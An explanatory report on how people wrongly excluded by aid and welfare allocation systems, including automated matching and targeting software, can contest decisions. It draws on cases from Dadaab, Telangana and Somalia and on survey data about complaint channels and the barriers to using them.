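# Contesting AI allocation decisions when people have little power to complain

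## What does it mean to contest an allocation decision?

Aid agencies and welfare offices rarely have enough for everyone in need, so they have to make allocation decisions, which determine who receives food, cash, shelter or a service, and how much. Officials long based these decisions on interviews, home visits and paper files. Software now does part of the work, and aid workers have begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and can use tools or act on records. Some of the decisions are wrong, and often only the affected people know it. Affected people are those living through a crisis or in poverty whom a programme exists to serve, whether or not it reaches them.

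Abdullahi Yasin Warsame, a Somali refugee in Kenya's Dadaab camps, lost his household's aid in February 2026. The household of 13, including ten children, had received rations that included 110 kilograms of rice, plus $43 in cash every two months. According to Radio Ergo's *Somali families cut off from aid after verification process in Dadaab* (2026), the authorities had classified the family as Kenyan citizens, who do not qualify. Abdullahi says that neither he, his wife nor his mother is Kenyan. He has complained many times, but often cannot get past the gates of the aid compounds. Staff tell him his card is no longer in the system, and he still does not know why.

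To overturn the decision, he would first need to see the basis for it. A decision record is a stored account of the data, rules, software versions and steps that produced one decision. Such a record might show a national identity card in a similar name, or an old registration by a relative. Without it, he can only deny the conclusion. He would then need evidence and an official with the power to act on it. That official may not work where he collects his food, because Kenya's Department of Refugee Services drew up the list of people to remove, while the UN World Food Programme (WFP) supplies the rations. Finally, someone would have to reactivate his card and decide what to do about the months of rations he missed.

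His account may be mistaken, and the government had a reason to check. Some Kenyans have registered as refugees, and an official told the news agency IPS that the department had removed at least 14,000 of them from the refugee database since 2019 and had 26,000 left to remove. Radio Ergo reported that about 39,000 people lost their entitlement in February. The UN refugee agency's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026) gives about 38,000 closed records for the December 2025 verification. Many of those removals may be correct. Radio Ergo describes the use of a register and a list, and nothing in its account points to AI.

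### Complaint, appeal and remedy

Abdullahi needs something slightly different from a complaint. Feedback is anything affected people tell an agency about its work, and it doesn't oblige the agency to revisit a decision. A complaint is a statement that an organisation has done wrong or broken a commitment, and it calls for an answer. Thomas (2019), in *CHS Alliance Support to Complaints and Feedback Mechanisms*, warned that grouping the two together is bad for both, because staff have to analyse feedback to adjust a programme, whereas an allegation of sexual abuse or fraud needs immediate action and protection for the people involved.

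An appeal is narrower than a complaint. The person appealing asks a body to reconsider one decision and replace it if it was wrong. An agency can answer a complaint with an apology or an explanation, without restoring a ration it cut.

A grievance mechanism consists of the channels, staff and rules through which an organisation receives, decides and answers complaints and appeals. When feedback goes through the same channels, the totals can obscure what happened to the appeals. WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025* counts 19,654 cases in the agency's community feedback system, 99 percent of them "successfully closed". A case can be closed because someone restored a ration or because someone explained to the caller why there would be none.

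A decision is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it and have it changed when the challenge is sound. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses a weaker definition, in which contestability means giving a person enough information to demand that the decision be revoked. Information is clearly part of contestability, but it doesn't help a person who can't get their challenge heard.

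Their paper is more useful for distinguishing contesting from algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision from a model in future. Their example is a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Recourse takes the applicant's record as true, but people who contest a past decision are often disputing the record itself. Abdullahi, for example, says he is not Kenyan, so telling him that he would qualify if he weren't does not help him.

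Huang and Grote also distinguish both ideas from justifying a model as a whole. Developers and agencies have to show that a model is reliable across everyone it assesses, but a model with a good overall record can still be wrong about one family. When a decision is contested, the person who suffered the error has to find it.

A remedy is what follows a successful challenge, such as reinstatement, back payment or a changed rule.

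### How software allocates

How a person can challenge a decision depends on how the software reached it. The error people most often picture is a failed database check, in which software searches income, property or registration records for an entry that disqualifies the applicant. South Africa has screened grant applicants this way, as has the Indian state of Telangana, whose Samagra Vedika system draws on up to 30 government databases. Because names and addresses vary between databases, the system has to estimate which entries belong to the same person.

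Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living. The software wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and car owners cannot hold a subsidised food card. Amnesty International (2024) raised human rights concerns based on the same investigation. Telangana's officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but in Bee's case they accepted the match. Errors of this kind can at least be proved, and with a non-profit's help Bee traced the car's registration number to its real owner.

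A proxy means test offers less to get hold of. It is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits that are easy to observe, such as its size and housing. Analysts survey a sample of households in detail, work out statistically how well each trait predicts spending, and turn the results into weights. Every other household then gets a score of roughly this form:

score = constant + (weight 1 × household size) + (weight 2 × roof type) + …

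Households that score on the poor side of a cut-off receive help. The formula's weights describe averages, so a family whose only earner died last month is still scored on its roof and the number of people in the household. The estimate can be wrong even when every entry is correct, which leaves the family with no factual error to point to. It has to argue that the formula does not fit its case, and the programme needs a rule that lets staff accept that argument.

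Kenya's refugee operation uses similar data to sort households. According to UNHCR, it places them in four levels of need based on socio-economic indicators in a social registry.

Machine-learned targeting goes further, replacing the short formula with a model that finds its own patterns in past data and can use far more variables, such as phone use or satellite images of a neighbourhood. The model may predict poverty better than a formula based on a handful of household traits. But often nobody can state in a sentence why one household fell below the line, so the household has to challenge the result without being given a reason for it.

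Fraud-detection software flags claims that are likely to be false or duplicated, and the harm comes when an office stops payment because of the flag alone. Telangana's Samagra Vedika began as a police tool for profiling people of interest. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the investigators that such systems cost money and governments have to show a return, which gives them an incentive to catch more fraud even if that means more false alarms. His argument about incentives does not show what Telangana did, but it is a reason to ask for the false-alarm rate of any system whose owner promotes it for the money it saves.

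All of these methods can also be used in an agent chain, in which several AI agents, often from different organisations, each act on the output of the one before. One agent might read registration files, another merge duplicates, another score households, and the last draft the list and the notices. The agent that writes to the family may then have no record of the step where the mistake happened.

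*How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy, 2026), a survey run with Data Friendly Space, gathered 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries in January 2026. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that 30 percent of respondents were using custom-built AI agents, a term that did not appear in the 2025 survey, and 75 percent used AI daily or weekly. Only 23 percent had a formal AI policy, ranging from 13 percent among local organisations to 39 percent among UN agencies.

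These figures measure how staff use AI, not how many eligibility decisions are automated, and a "custom-built agent" could be a tool that summarises reports. In Devex's *The AI skills global development professionals need in 2026*, Parkinson says use is clustered around document review, translation and daily operations. Some organisations are building for wider use. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), for example, has a platform for making agents in fields from protection and education to refugee resettlement. One respondent in the January survey, a senior leader at a Somali organisation, hoped that AI would bring "better targeting of assistance". The tools and the interest exist, but the survey is not evidence that chains of agents already decide who gets food.

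### Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion

Wrongful exclusion means refusing or removing someone who meets the programme's own criteria, and wrongful inclusion means giving the benefit to someone who does not meet them. A person can need aid and still be correctly excluded under those criteria, as another Dadaab family shows. Abshiro Adan Ibrahim applied for Kenyan citizenship, received it in 2025, and lost food aid for her family of eight in the same February cut. If the rule reserves aid for refugees who are not citizens, she was correctly excluded even though she is hungry, and an appeal would fail. She might still have a sound complaint, since she told Radio Ergo that she would not have applied for citizenship if she had known the consequence.

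Scarcity produces many cases like hers. allAfrica's *Funding Shortages Force WFP to Prioritise Food Assistance for Refugees in Malawi* (2026) describes WFP's plan to pay $8 a month each, half the cost of a person's food needs, to the 35,000 most vulnerable people in Dzaleka, a camp of more than 65,000. If the assessment correctly places someone just outside the 35,000, their grievance is with the budget, and no appeal can settle it. Someone placed there by mistake has grounds for appeal, but if the number of places is fixed, a successful appeal takes a place from somebody else or shrinks everyone's share.

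Only people who are excluded have reason to appeal. A family that receives rations by mistake has reason to keep quiet, although a neighbour may report it. Appeals therefore correct only wrongful exclusions, and agencies look for wrongful inclusions themselves through verification drives like the one in Dadaab. Those drives can wrongly exclude more people.

Whether wrongful inclusion or wrongful exclusion deserves more effort depends on the place. In 2025 WFP stopped giving equal rations to everyone in Kenya's Kakuma camp, and at first cut off the two categories it judged least vulnerable, about a third of 300,000 people. Researchers who interviewed refugees there argued, in allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, that wrongful inclusion does little harm in such a camp. Nearly everyone is poor, and families with slightly more are expected to share it, but a wrongly excluded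 household can be left with nothing.

WFP defends sorting households on the grounds that equal shares had fallen to 32 percent of a minimum food basket by the middle of 2025. By December the three neediest categories were receiving 60, 40 and 20 percent, though new donations paid for part of that rise. From February to September 2026 WFP raised the first two figures to 80 and 60 percent. Sorting can do more for the households judged neediest. But WFP estimates that 82 percent of refugee households depended fully on aid in 2025, which supports the researchers' view that a household placed in the wrong category has little else to live on.

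### The steps of a challenge

A wrongly excluded person has to get through seven steps to recover the benefit, and people drop out at each. The person must first know that someone made a decision. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice, so some holders presumably found out at the shop. The person must then understand the decision well enough to say what is wrong with it.

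They must then reach a complaint channel. Yahya (2025), a refugee and researcher in Kakuma, writes in *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* that he finds it difficult to file a complaint about his own category because he has no job and no income. WFP reports that it set up a dedicated mechanism with UNHCR and the Kenyan government, and that more than 12,000 complaints came in after the categorisation. Both accounts can be true, because the 12,000 figure counts only the complaints that got through, not how many other people tried or wanted to complain.

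A person who can reach the channel must dare to use it, which is harder when the body receiving the complaint also controls the food. Someone with authority must then hear the case. Officials left Bee's renewal application pending for four years before rejecting it. The person must also win the case. When Bee proved that the car was not her husband's, officials admitted the error but refused her again, this time saying her family earned too much, which the investigators say was untrue.

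People who win a challenge may still receive nothing. The High Court of Telangana ruled that Maher Bee, another woman whom the software had linked to a car, is eligible for a card whenever the state next issues new ones.

The share of errors that individual challenges correct is the product of the pass rates:

share corrected = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇

Each p is the share of people who pass a step, out of those who passed all the earlier steps. The rates below are invented only to show how the multiplication works for 10,000 wrongly excluded people.

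| Step | Invented pass rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a decision was made | 80% | 8,000 |
| Understands it | 50% | 4,000 |
| Can reach a channel | 60% | 2,400 |
| Dares to use it | 50% | 1,200 |
| Is heard | 75% | 900 |
| Wins | 60% | 540 |
| Receives the remedy | 80% | 432 |

About 4.3 percent of the errors end in a remedy, although none of the seven rates is below 50 percent. The process looks much better to staff in the appeals office, who uphold 60 percent of the cases they hear. Raising that to 90 percent would bring the number of people who get a remedy to 648. If everyone who knew of the decision understood it, the number would be 864, provided the later rates held. They might not, because people who needed help to understand a notice may also be more afraid to complain or have weaker paperwork. Even if all seven rates were 90 percent, only 48 percent of the errors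 would end in a remedy.

Real programmes seldom publish numbers for every step. Telangana comes closer than most, because in April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to re-check some 1.9 million cancelled cards in the field. The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471. The investigators read the 7.5 percent approval rate as a minimum for the share of cards that the state had wrongly rejected. That reading is too strong for the cancelled cards as a whole, because people with a good claim were probably more likely to apply. Based on the approvals alone, the minimum is about 0.8 percent of all cancelled cards. The true share could be well above either figure if officials turned down valid claims, as the investigators say they did with Bismillah Bee's. The approvals also leave out any rightful holders of the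 roughly 1.4 million cancelled cards for which nobody applied.

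## How do aid complaint channels work, and whom do they reach?

Aid agencies usually offer several ways to complain. ALNAP, a network of aid organisations that studies the sector's performance, listed complaint boxes, text messages, social media, hotlines and contact through community leaders in the 2022 edition of its review, *The State of the Humanitarian System*. Many camps also have a help desk or a committee of residents who pass problems on.

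Each channel suits some people better than others. A complaint box lets people complain without queuing in front of their neighbours, but they have to be able to write, and somebody has to empty the box. Hotline callers need a phone, a signal and an operator who speaks their language. People can use a help desk without reading or owning anything, though an older person may be unable to walk there. Committee members live close by, but in some programmes they also helped choose who gets aid. A messaging app leaves the sender with a written copy, which is useful if the agency loses track of the case.

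### One complaint, from intake to reply

Suppose a woman in a displacement site in Doolow, a Somali town on the Ethiopian border, finds that her food card no longer works. The organisation that manages the site does not issue food, but its staff walk around the shelters asking about problems, and she tells one of them. ReliefWeb's *Somalia* (2026) analyses the feedback that three site management organisations collected in several districts from January to March 2026. Staff on their rounds took in 67 percent of the entries, information desks 22 percent and a hotline 11 percent. This fits ALNAP's finding that most people in other crises prefer to talk to someone in person.

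The staff member then opens a ticket, typically with the woman's name or household number, the place, the date and a topic. Most feedback in Doolow concerned "Food Ration" and "SCOPE Card", the card for WFP's registration system. A label like "Food Ration" can cover a plea for more food, a report that a trader gave short measure, or a claim that an agency wrongly removed a household from its list. Only the last of these is an appeal. If the ticket describes the woman's complaint only by topic, the next reader may not realise that she is disputing a decision.

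Staff then separate sensitive reports, such as allegations of sexual exploitation or fraud, from routine ones, and pass the sensitive ones to a few people trained to investigate in confidence. A report of a dead card is routine. If the woman adds that someone asked her for money to reactivate it, she has also made a sensitive report, and each report needs its own ticket. Otherwise the investigators may look into the bribe while nobody repairs the card.

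The site manager refers the routine ticket to the organisation that can act on it, in this case the food provider. The provider is supposed to check its register, decide, and record an outcome. Someone then has to find the woman and tell her the outcome.

A complaint can also fail before anyone writes it down. Loop runs a platform where people can leave feedback about aid by phone. According to Loop's *Somalia & Somaliland Q1 Deep Dive Report January to March 2026* (2026), it received 30,167 calls in those three months, published 3,650 pieces of feedback and handled 353 sensitive reports. Loop had limited the calls it took because a 200 percent surge in reports in November and December had overwhelmed it. It received about eight calls for each item it published, but some were probably repeats or dropped lines, so this ratio does not give the share of complaints that went unrecorded. Anyone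 who gave up during the restriction, though, would have left no recorded complaint.

### Losses at referral

Unusually, the Somali site managers publish what became of the tickets they sent to other organisations. ReliefWeb's *Somalia* for October to December 2025 gives the figures for the previous quarter.

| | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback entries | 19,296 | 9,594 |
| Completed referrals | 17,363 | 5,223 |
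| Resolved | 4% | 4% |
| Marked unresolved | 95% | 29% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 1% | 67% |

The share of referrals that were resolved stayed at 4 percent, even though the unresolved share fell from 95 to 29 percent. The number resolved dropped from about 700 to about 200. The unresolved share fell because two-thirds of the "completed" referrals in 2026 are recorded as neither resolved nor unresolved. The 2026 analysis puts the 4 percent rate 20 percentage points below the baseline, which implies a usual rate of about 24 percent.

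Providers mostly gave "Lack of funding" or "Being Assessed" as the reason cases were unresolved. "Being Assessed" is an odd reason to give for a completed referral. A household in this position has not received a refusal it could challenge, and the site manager no longer has an open case on file to follow up.

Two topics accounted for more than half of the referrals that providers resolved in early 2026. Providers resolved 20 percent of 173 referrals about mobile money and 16 percent of 543 about water deliveries by truck, or around 120 cases in total. They resolved about 2 percent of all other referrals. A provider can often fix a missing payment or a dry tank with one transfer or delivery, whereas a bigger ration or a new latrine needs a budget, which may be why the rates differ so much.

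The 4 percent shows how rarely people get what they asked for when a ticket passes from one organisation to another. It can't be read as the success rate of appeals, because most of these tickets seem to be requests for aid. But an appeal about a food card would also have to pass between organisations, from staff who have no power over the register to people who control it but have never met the complainant.

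People also have trouble knowing where to complain. ALNAP found that in some crises, so many organisations were working, each with its own complaint mechanism, that recipients were unsure who had supplied which aid and whom to tell about a problem. A shared system like the Somali one means they don't have to work this out, but it makes every case depend on a referral.

Feedback has kept falling. The site managers received 21,056 entries in the third quarter of 2025. *Somalia* (2026), by the aid group ACTED and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), counts 5,174 tickets at IOM and 29 at ACTED for April to June 2026. ReliefWeb described needs as escalating at the end of 2025, while funding cuts affected the complaint mechanism itself. The site managers reported more than 80 staff in each quarter from late 2025 on, so a loss of staff does not obviously explain the drop. People may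 have stopped asking after a quarter in which 95 percent of completed referrals came back unresolved, or the staff may have covered fewer sites. Either way, the drop is probably not a sign of satisfaction.

### What recipients say about the channels

Tickets only describe people who complained, so researchers have to survey people to learn about the rest, as ALNAP has done for each recent edition of its review. The newest edition, published in September 2026, covers 2022 to 2025. The Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing less with less* reports that 67 percent of aid practitioners rated their targeting of the people in most urgent need as good or excellent in 2025, but only 51 percent of recipients agreed, even though all of them had received some aid. Just 53 percent of recipients said the aid met their most important needs.

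The gap between staff and recipients may be partly due to the different answer options they were given. In the 2022 edition, practitioners chose between poor, fair, good and excellent, while recipients could say only yes, partially or no. If ALNAP kept those scales, a practitioner with a lukewarm view could pick "good", while a recipient with the same view had to pick "partially".

In the 2022 edition, 33 percent of recipients said they could give feedback or complain, compared with 36 percent in 2018. Thirty-six percent said agencies communicated their plans and activities well. ALNAP's *Research components overview* (2022) reports that the survey reached 5,487 people by phone in Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), Ethiopia, Iraq, Lebanon and a sixth country that ALNAP did not name for security reasons. ALNAP left Bangladesh out of the combined results because 84 percent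 of respondents there had received their aid from the government. The 33 percent figure is therefore based on roughly 4,500 people.

Some of the other two-thirds answered "partially" rather than "no". That answer could mean almost yes or almost no, so ALNAP bases most of its analysis on the clear answers. It also warns that the low score for communication may reflect how many respondents lived in areas of active conflict.

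About half of aid recipients surveyed in the DRC said they had been able to give feedback or complain, compared with fewer than one in five in Tigray, the Ethiopian region then at war, where agencies had little access. The war probably explains much of the difference, but the survey method may explain some of it. The survey company used text messages in the DRC and voice calls in Ethiopia, so everyone who answered in the DRC could read and reply to a text. Such people are likely to find a complaint channel easier to use than neighbours who can't.

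Good relations with staff are a poor guide to whether people can complain. In the same survey, 73 percent said aid workers treated them with dignity. Even if everyone who said they could complain was in that group, around 40 percent of all respondents felt respected but did not say they could give feedback or complain.

In the survey, people who had given feedback were 2.9 times more likely to say that aid workers treated them with dignity. But those who reported only a partial chance to respond rated their treatment lower than those who reported no chance. ALNAP suggested that a poor mechanism may be worse than none, because it raises expectations and then disappoints them. ALNAP's *Crisis-affected populations, accountability and dignity* (2022) describes the pattern in terms of consultation and says it "requires further investigation".

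Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show that a half-working channel lowered anyone's sense of dignity. People who have had some contact with an agency have also had more chances of a bad encounter, and someone inclined to answer "partially" to one question may answer the next more critically too. Still, ALNAP's explanation fits what recipients said in interviews. Refugees in Lebanon, for instance, had renamed a joint UN hotline the "coldline".

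### Knowing, using and getting a reply

A person who says they are "able to give feedback or complain" might know a hotline number, have called it, or have once spoken to a visiting aid worker. None of these means that anyone answered. Suppose all 1,000 adults in a camp know the number, 100 have called it, and 50 of those callers got a reply. The agency could truthfully publish 100 percent (awareness), 10 percent (use), 50 percent (replies to callers) or 5 percent (adults who complained and got a reply). A reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know what it measures and out of how many people.

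Low awareness of complaint channels is a persistent problem. ALNAP reported that people often did not know how to approach agencies, and that agencies had not considered local languages when designing their channels. Knowing which number to call is also of limited use to someone who does not know how the agency chose its recipients. ALNAP found that poor communication about selection criteria worried recipients and set communities against each other. A mother who knows that household size counts can report that the list shows four people in her home instead of nine. Without that knowledge, she can only say that her family is hungry, which staff will probably log as a request rather than a complaint.

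A group can use a complaint channel often without having its complaints heard. Women and girls gave 88 percent of the Somali feedback in early 2026. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Who gets heard?* offers one explanation for such a high share, based on interviews about an aid call centre. Women called more because they ran the household and were the first to face a shortage of food or medicine, and people used the line to ask for help and to say thank you as well as to complain. In Somalia, too, 97 percent of those who gave feedback spoke for their whole household, so a woman may call often about food without ever raising a problem of her own.

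Recipients' bleakest accounts are about getting a reply. A resident of a camp in Bangladesh told ALNAP's researchers that an answer could take up to six months and that people grew tired of waiting. By this person's count, residents had complained about one drain at least 300 times in three years and heard nothing. An agency could still count all 300 complaints as evidence that people use its channel.

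Some surveys measure whether people feel they can influence aid, which is a more demanding test than whether they have access to a complaint channel. Ground Truth Solutions, a research organisation that interviews people in crises about the aid they get, found that 36 percent of respondents in DRC and the Central African Republic felt they could influence the response, according to ALNAP's *Putting people at the centre*. ALNAP's own figure for communication is also 36 percent, but this is a coincidence. Ground Truth Solutions' *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset* (2025) draws on more than 34,000 conversations in 12 countries over two years. It concludes that not enough aid is reaching the right people, and it calls for better information and more effort to reach the most marginalised.

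### Whom the surveys miss

A phone survey leaves out people without phones. At the time of ALNAP's 2022 edition, there were 39 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in Ethiopia and 46 in DRC, compared with 93 in Iraq. Phone owners tend to be male, younger, more urban and better off.

To find out how much this matters, ALNAP commissioned Ground Truth Solutions to compare answers from people interviewed face to face in five countries, some of whom could answer a text survey, some only a voice call, and some neither. At country level, the researchers found no significant, systematic difference between people who used phones and people who did not. People willing to answer by text differed from those without a phone on some questions in some countries, but not in a consistent direction. ALNAP did not treat this as proof that its survey was free of bias, but the findings suggest that leaving out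 people without phones distorts the results less than one might fear, at least among people who receive aid.

The more serious omission comes from the survey's entry rule, which admitted only people who had received humanitarian aid in the past two years or whose family had. Someone like Abdullahi in Dadaab, who lost his rations in February 2026, would still qualify until early 2028, but a family that an agency wrongly turned away at the start would never qualify. ALNAP's own interviews point to such families. Recipients in Yemen and Lebanon described neighbours who missed a distribution because they were too ashamed to answer the selection questions.

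If a programme reaches only 70 of the 100 families its criteria cover, and 33 percent of those 70 can complain, that makes about 23 families. The survey has no data on the other 30, so the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 23 to 53 percent. It is probably near the bottom of that range, because a family that no agency has registered has no card or case number to quote and may never meet the staff who take complaints.

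## What keeps people from complaining?

Even a registered family that knows the hotline number may not complain when an agency gets its case wrong. Sociologists of law found the same silence when they studied courts. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) argued that their field had neglected the many injuries that never reach an institution. They described three steps from an injury to a claim: naming, blaming and claiming.

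Naming means recognising that an experience has harmed you. "The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes" gives the example of shipyard workers who took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing asbestos insulation. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when the workers stopped seeing their breathlessness as normal. A refugee family can miss an error in the same way. If an agency has just cut everyone's rations, a household that gets food for four people instead of nine may assume the cut is the reason.

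Blaming means holding somebody responsible and believing that something could be done. Claiming means telling the responsible party and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, there is a dispute, and a delay counts as a refusal if the claimant sees it as one. By this definition, some of the Somali households whose cases stayed at "Being Assessed" may have been in a dispute that no agency had recorded.

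Felstiner and colleagues argued that most injuries drop out during these early steps. Research on administrative burden helps explain why. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) developed the concept in *Administrative Burden* to describe what people go through when they deal with the state. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides the burden into learning costs (finding out that a service exists and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and effort spent on paperwork and other official demands) and psychological costs (the emotions the encounter brings up).

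Complaining imposes the same kinds of burdens as seeking public benefits. A wrongly excluded person has usually faced them once already, when applying. Moynihan has written that the effects of burdens accumulate, so someone who spent three days collecting papers for a failed registration may have little money or patience left for an appeal.

### Phones, distance and disability

*Accountability, Feedback & Complaints Mechanisms in Humanitarian Responses to Migration* (Kahn, 2020) cites a Red Cross survey in which 30 percent of refugees and migrants from Venezuela had no access to a mobile phone. Kahn wrote the guidance for the Start Network, a group of aid charities, after more than 30 interviews with staff of organisations that work with migrants.

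The phone barrier is much lower in Somalia. According to Humanitarian Practice Network, Somali women own phones about as often as men do, largely because the economy runs on mobile money. The charity Action Against Hunger also made its Somali line toll-free, so callers do not need credit. They do still need coverage, and CHS Alliance notes in *Trends in Sexual Exploitation, Abuse & Harassment (SEAH) in the Aid Sector* (2025) that remote areas often have none.

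People without a phone have to travel to complain. REACH's *Accountability to Affected Populations* (2026) presents a survey of 321 refugees from Ukraine in Moldova and longer interviews. Refugees described distance and poor health as obstacles to getting aid, and some who had received no aid said that security checks at agency offices made it harder to complain. Access is harder still for Abdullahi, who often cannot get past the gates of the aid compounds in Dadaab.

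Islamic Relief Worldwide (2022) describes social, organisational and environmental barriers for older people and people with disabilities. For example, a ramp lets a wheelchair user into the office but doesn't help a deaf person if the agency takes complaints only by phone. But age alone doesn't reliably predict who stays silent. In Ukraine, REACH found that residents knew about feedback channels but rarely used them, and that older people used them more than others did.

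### Reading, writing and being understood

Agencies often ask for complaints in writing. Ayala Iacucci and Levin (2025), in *Evaluation of Islamic Relief's field office complaints and feedback policy*, surveyed the charity's complaints officers as part of a study covering 26 countries. Eighty-seven percent said their office used complaint boxes, but only 48 percent said it had help desks. The evaluators listed literacy among the remaining barriers. Almost half of the officers said their office only sometimes or never consulted communities about the design of its complaint system.

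A phone line can let people complain without having to read. Action Against Hunger interviewed 105 people who had called its Somali line between January and March 2025. Of these, 69 percent had no formal education, and 73 percent had used the line more than once. The operators are women who collectively speak several languages. But the sample could not include people who never got through or could not make themselves understood.

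On migration routes, a single aid post may serve people from many countries, and the number of languages needed can grow quickly. Kahn gives the example of a British project to translate Covid-19 guidance for migrants, which started small and ended up covering 60 languages, some of them dialects with few speakers. An interpreter from the migrant's own country can solve the language problem, but some migrants may not want a compatriot in the room. Kahn notes that people from political, religious or sexual minorities sometimes avoid others from their country.

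Language probably matters more for appeals than for other feedback. An operator will understand a poorly translated request for food from words like "hungry" and "children". But a man who wants to explain that he has been mixed up with his cousin in the register needs precise words and an operator who listens closely enough to catch the distinction.

### Fear

Complaining in public can be frightening even when nobody makes a threat. Of the Somali callers whom Action Against Hunger interviewed, 41 percent said they never speak at community meetings. They included about 37 of the 66 women in the sample and 6 of the 39 men. But women made 671 calls to the phone line between January and October 2024, while men made 342. The charity's staff concluded that women can tell a female operator in private things they would not say in front of neighbours. Men took more part in public meetings, so an agency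 that relied on either channel alone would hear more from one sex than the other.

Some of the most detailed evidence on fear comes from cases of sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment, in which the perpetrator may also control the victim's access to aid. The *SEAH Harmonised Reporting Scheme (HRS) Snapshot* (2026), based on anonymised reports collected by CHS Alliance, a network of aid organisations, covers 145 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. Half were against aid recipients or people in their communities. Victims reported only 15 percent of these community incidents, or about 11 cases. Twenty-nine percent came in through complaint mechanisms: 16 percent by app or email, 8 percent by hotline and 5 percent through complaint boxes. Baldwin (2026), in *What 1,000 SEAH-reported incidents tell us about safeguarding risks*, writes that the vast majority of disclosures go to someone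 the person knows and trusts.

Aid workers reported 32 percent of the incidents in which they were the victims, about twice the share for victims in the community. Fear can't explain all of that gap, because aid workers are also more likely to have an email account and to know the procedure.

In the earlier CHS Alliance data, for October 2024 to March 2025, victims themselves reported 31 percent of harassment incidents, 21 percent of exploitation incidents and only 8 percent of sexual abuse incidents. The victims' age, rather than the severity of the harm, may explain this difference, because girls made up 55 percent of the victims of abuse and no more than a quarter in the other two categories, and children rarely report for themselves. CHS Alliance's *Safeguarding children from sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment* (2026) found that children had directly reported only 9 percent of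 the incidents against them since the scheme began.

A scheme that collects reports has no data on why other people never reported. Its data do show that fear can persist after a case is known. In the 2026 snapshot, 18 percent of the victims who worked for aid organisations declined help. The main reasons victims in this group went without help included worries about confidentiality and fear of retaliation. An organisation already knew about these cases, so the same worries are probably at least as strong among people who have told nobody.

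Fear of losing aid matters most for allocation decisions. Sexual exploitation includes demanding sex in exchange for aid, and a man who can put a woman on a distribution list may also be able to take her off it. CHS Alliance found that reports of exploitation were more likely than other reports to leave the perpetrator unidentified, and suggested that victims may be afraid of losing aid. The Open University says in training material on reporting abuse that survivors may also fear a report will stop aid to the whole community. A woman who lost her ration because she refused sex can't fully explain her appeal without reporting the man who demanded it.

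The nearest person to complain to may be the wrong one. In the 2026 snapshot, 21 percent of alleged perpetrators in community incidents were volunteers or "incentive workers", who get a small allowance and often come from the community itself. People may hesitate to report someone who lives among them and whose relatives they meet every day. In the Islamic Relief evaluation, about 60 percent of staff said that fear of exposure or stigma keeps people from reporting abuse. This is the staff's impression, but they have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own system.

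Migrants without papers have another reason to keep quiet: a complaint can reveal where they are. An aid worker in Agadez, a transit town in Niger, told Kahn that after a change in the law migrants hid on the edge of the city and were wary of coming out even for mobile clinics or water. Migrants may avoid a government-run hotline for the same reason. In one European reception centre, government representatives sat in on an aid group's discussions with residents and cut off any topic except the group's services. On some routes, smugglers decide whether aid workers can speak to migrants, and the smugglers have no incentive to let in people who warn of the dangers ahead.

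Fear is not the main barrier everywhere. When REACH asked refugees in Moldova what would make them more willing to use complaint channels, only 5 percent mentioned protection from retaliation. A few interviewees worried that others would see a complaint as "snitching" or that they would lose aid for complaining, and frightened people may hide their fear from an interviewer. These refugees also lived under a legal protection scheme in a country at peace. The figure would probably be higher in a camp where an armed group controls the food queue.

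### Aid as a gift, and complaints as a waste of time

Many people who don't complain have reasons other than fear, and some think they have no right to. Aid organisations told Kahn that migrants often do not see themselves as entitled to the help they get, and that in virtually every region they disliked the word "complaint". Many organisations therefore ask for "feedback" or "input" instead. The softer wording may bring more people forward, but staff may then log an appeal as feedback.

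This belief prevents what Felstiner and colleagues call blaming, because if food aid is a gift, a giver who leaves someone out has broken no rule. Lough, Barbelet and Njeri (2022), in *Inclusion and exclusion in humanitarian action*, suggest that agencies contribute to the problem. In a three-year study that included Nigeria, Bangladesh, Jordan and the Philippines, they found that agencies usually described inclusion as meeting needs and said little about rights. In their view, this made it harder for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to hold aid providers to account.

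Other people believe they are entitled to aid but expect a complaint to achieve nothing. In Moldova, 91 percent of refugees knew about the complaint channels and how to use them, yet only 12 percent had submitted a complaint in the past year. The figure was 17 percent among refugees who had recently received aid and 3 percent among those who had not. Most of those who had not complained said they had nothing to report. But 15 percent of non-recipients had something to report and did not report it, compared with 4 percent of recipients.

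Of the 24 people who kept quiet in this way, 20 said they did not think speaking up would make a difference. That group is small, but the wider sample answered similarly, with 91 percent saying they would be more willing to use the channels if they knew someone would act on what they said. One refugee quoted in REACH's *Accountability to Affected Populations in the Moldova Refugee Response* (2026) had received replies to thank-you messages and wanted agencies to answer complaints too.

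Only 13 percent of the non-recipients considered the selection criteria fair, while 44 percent called them partly fair and 34 percent unfair. More than half of the non-recipients had chosen not to apply, so these figures don't show that agencies had wrongly excluded them. But some who had applied described a rejection without a clear reason, and some were told that they were not eligible to complain, which turns away people who might have grounds for an appeal.

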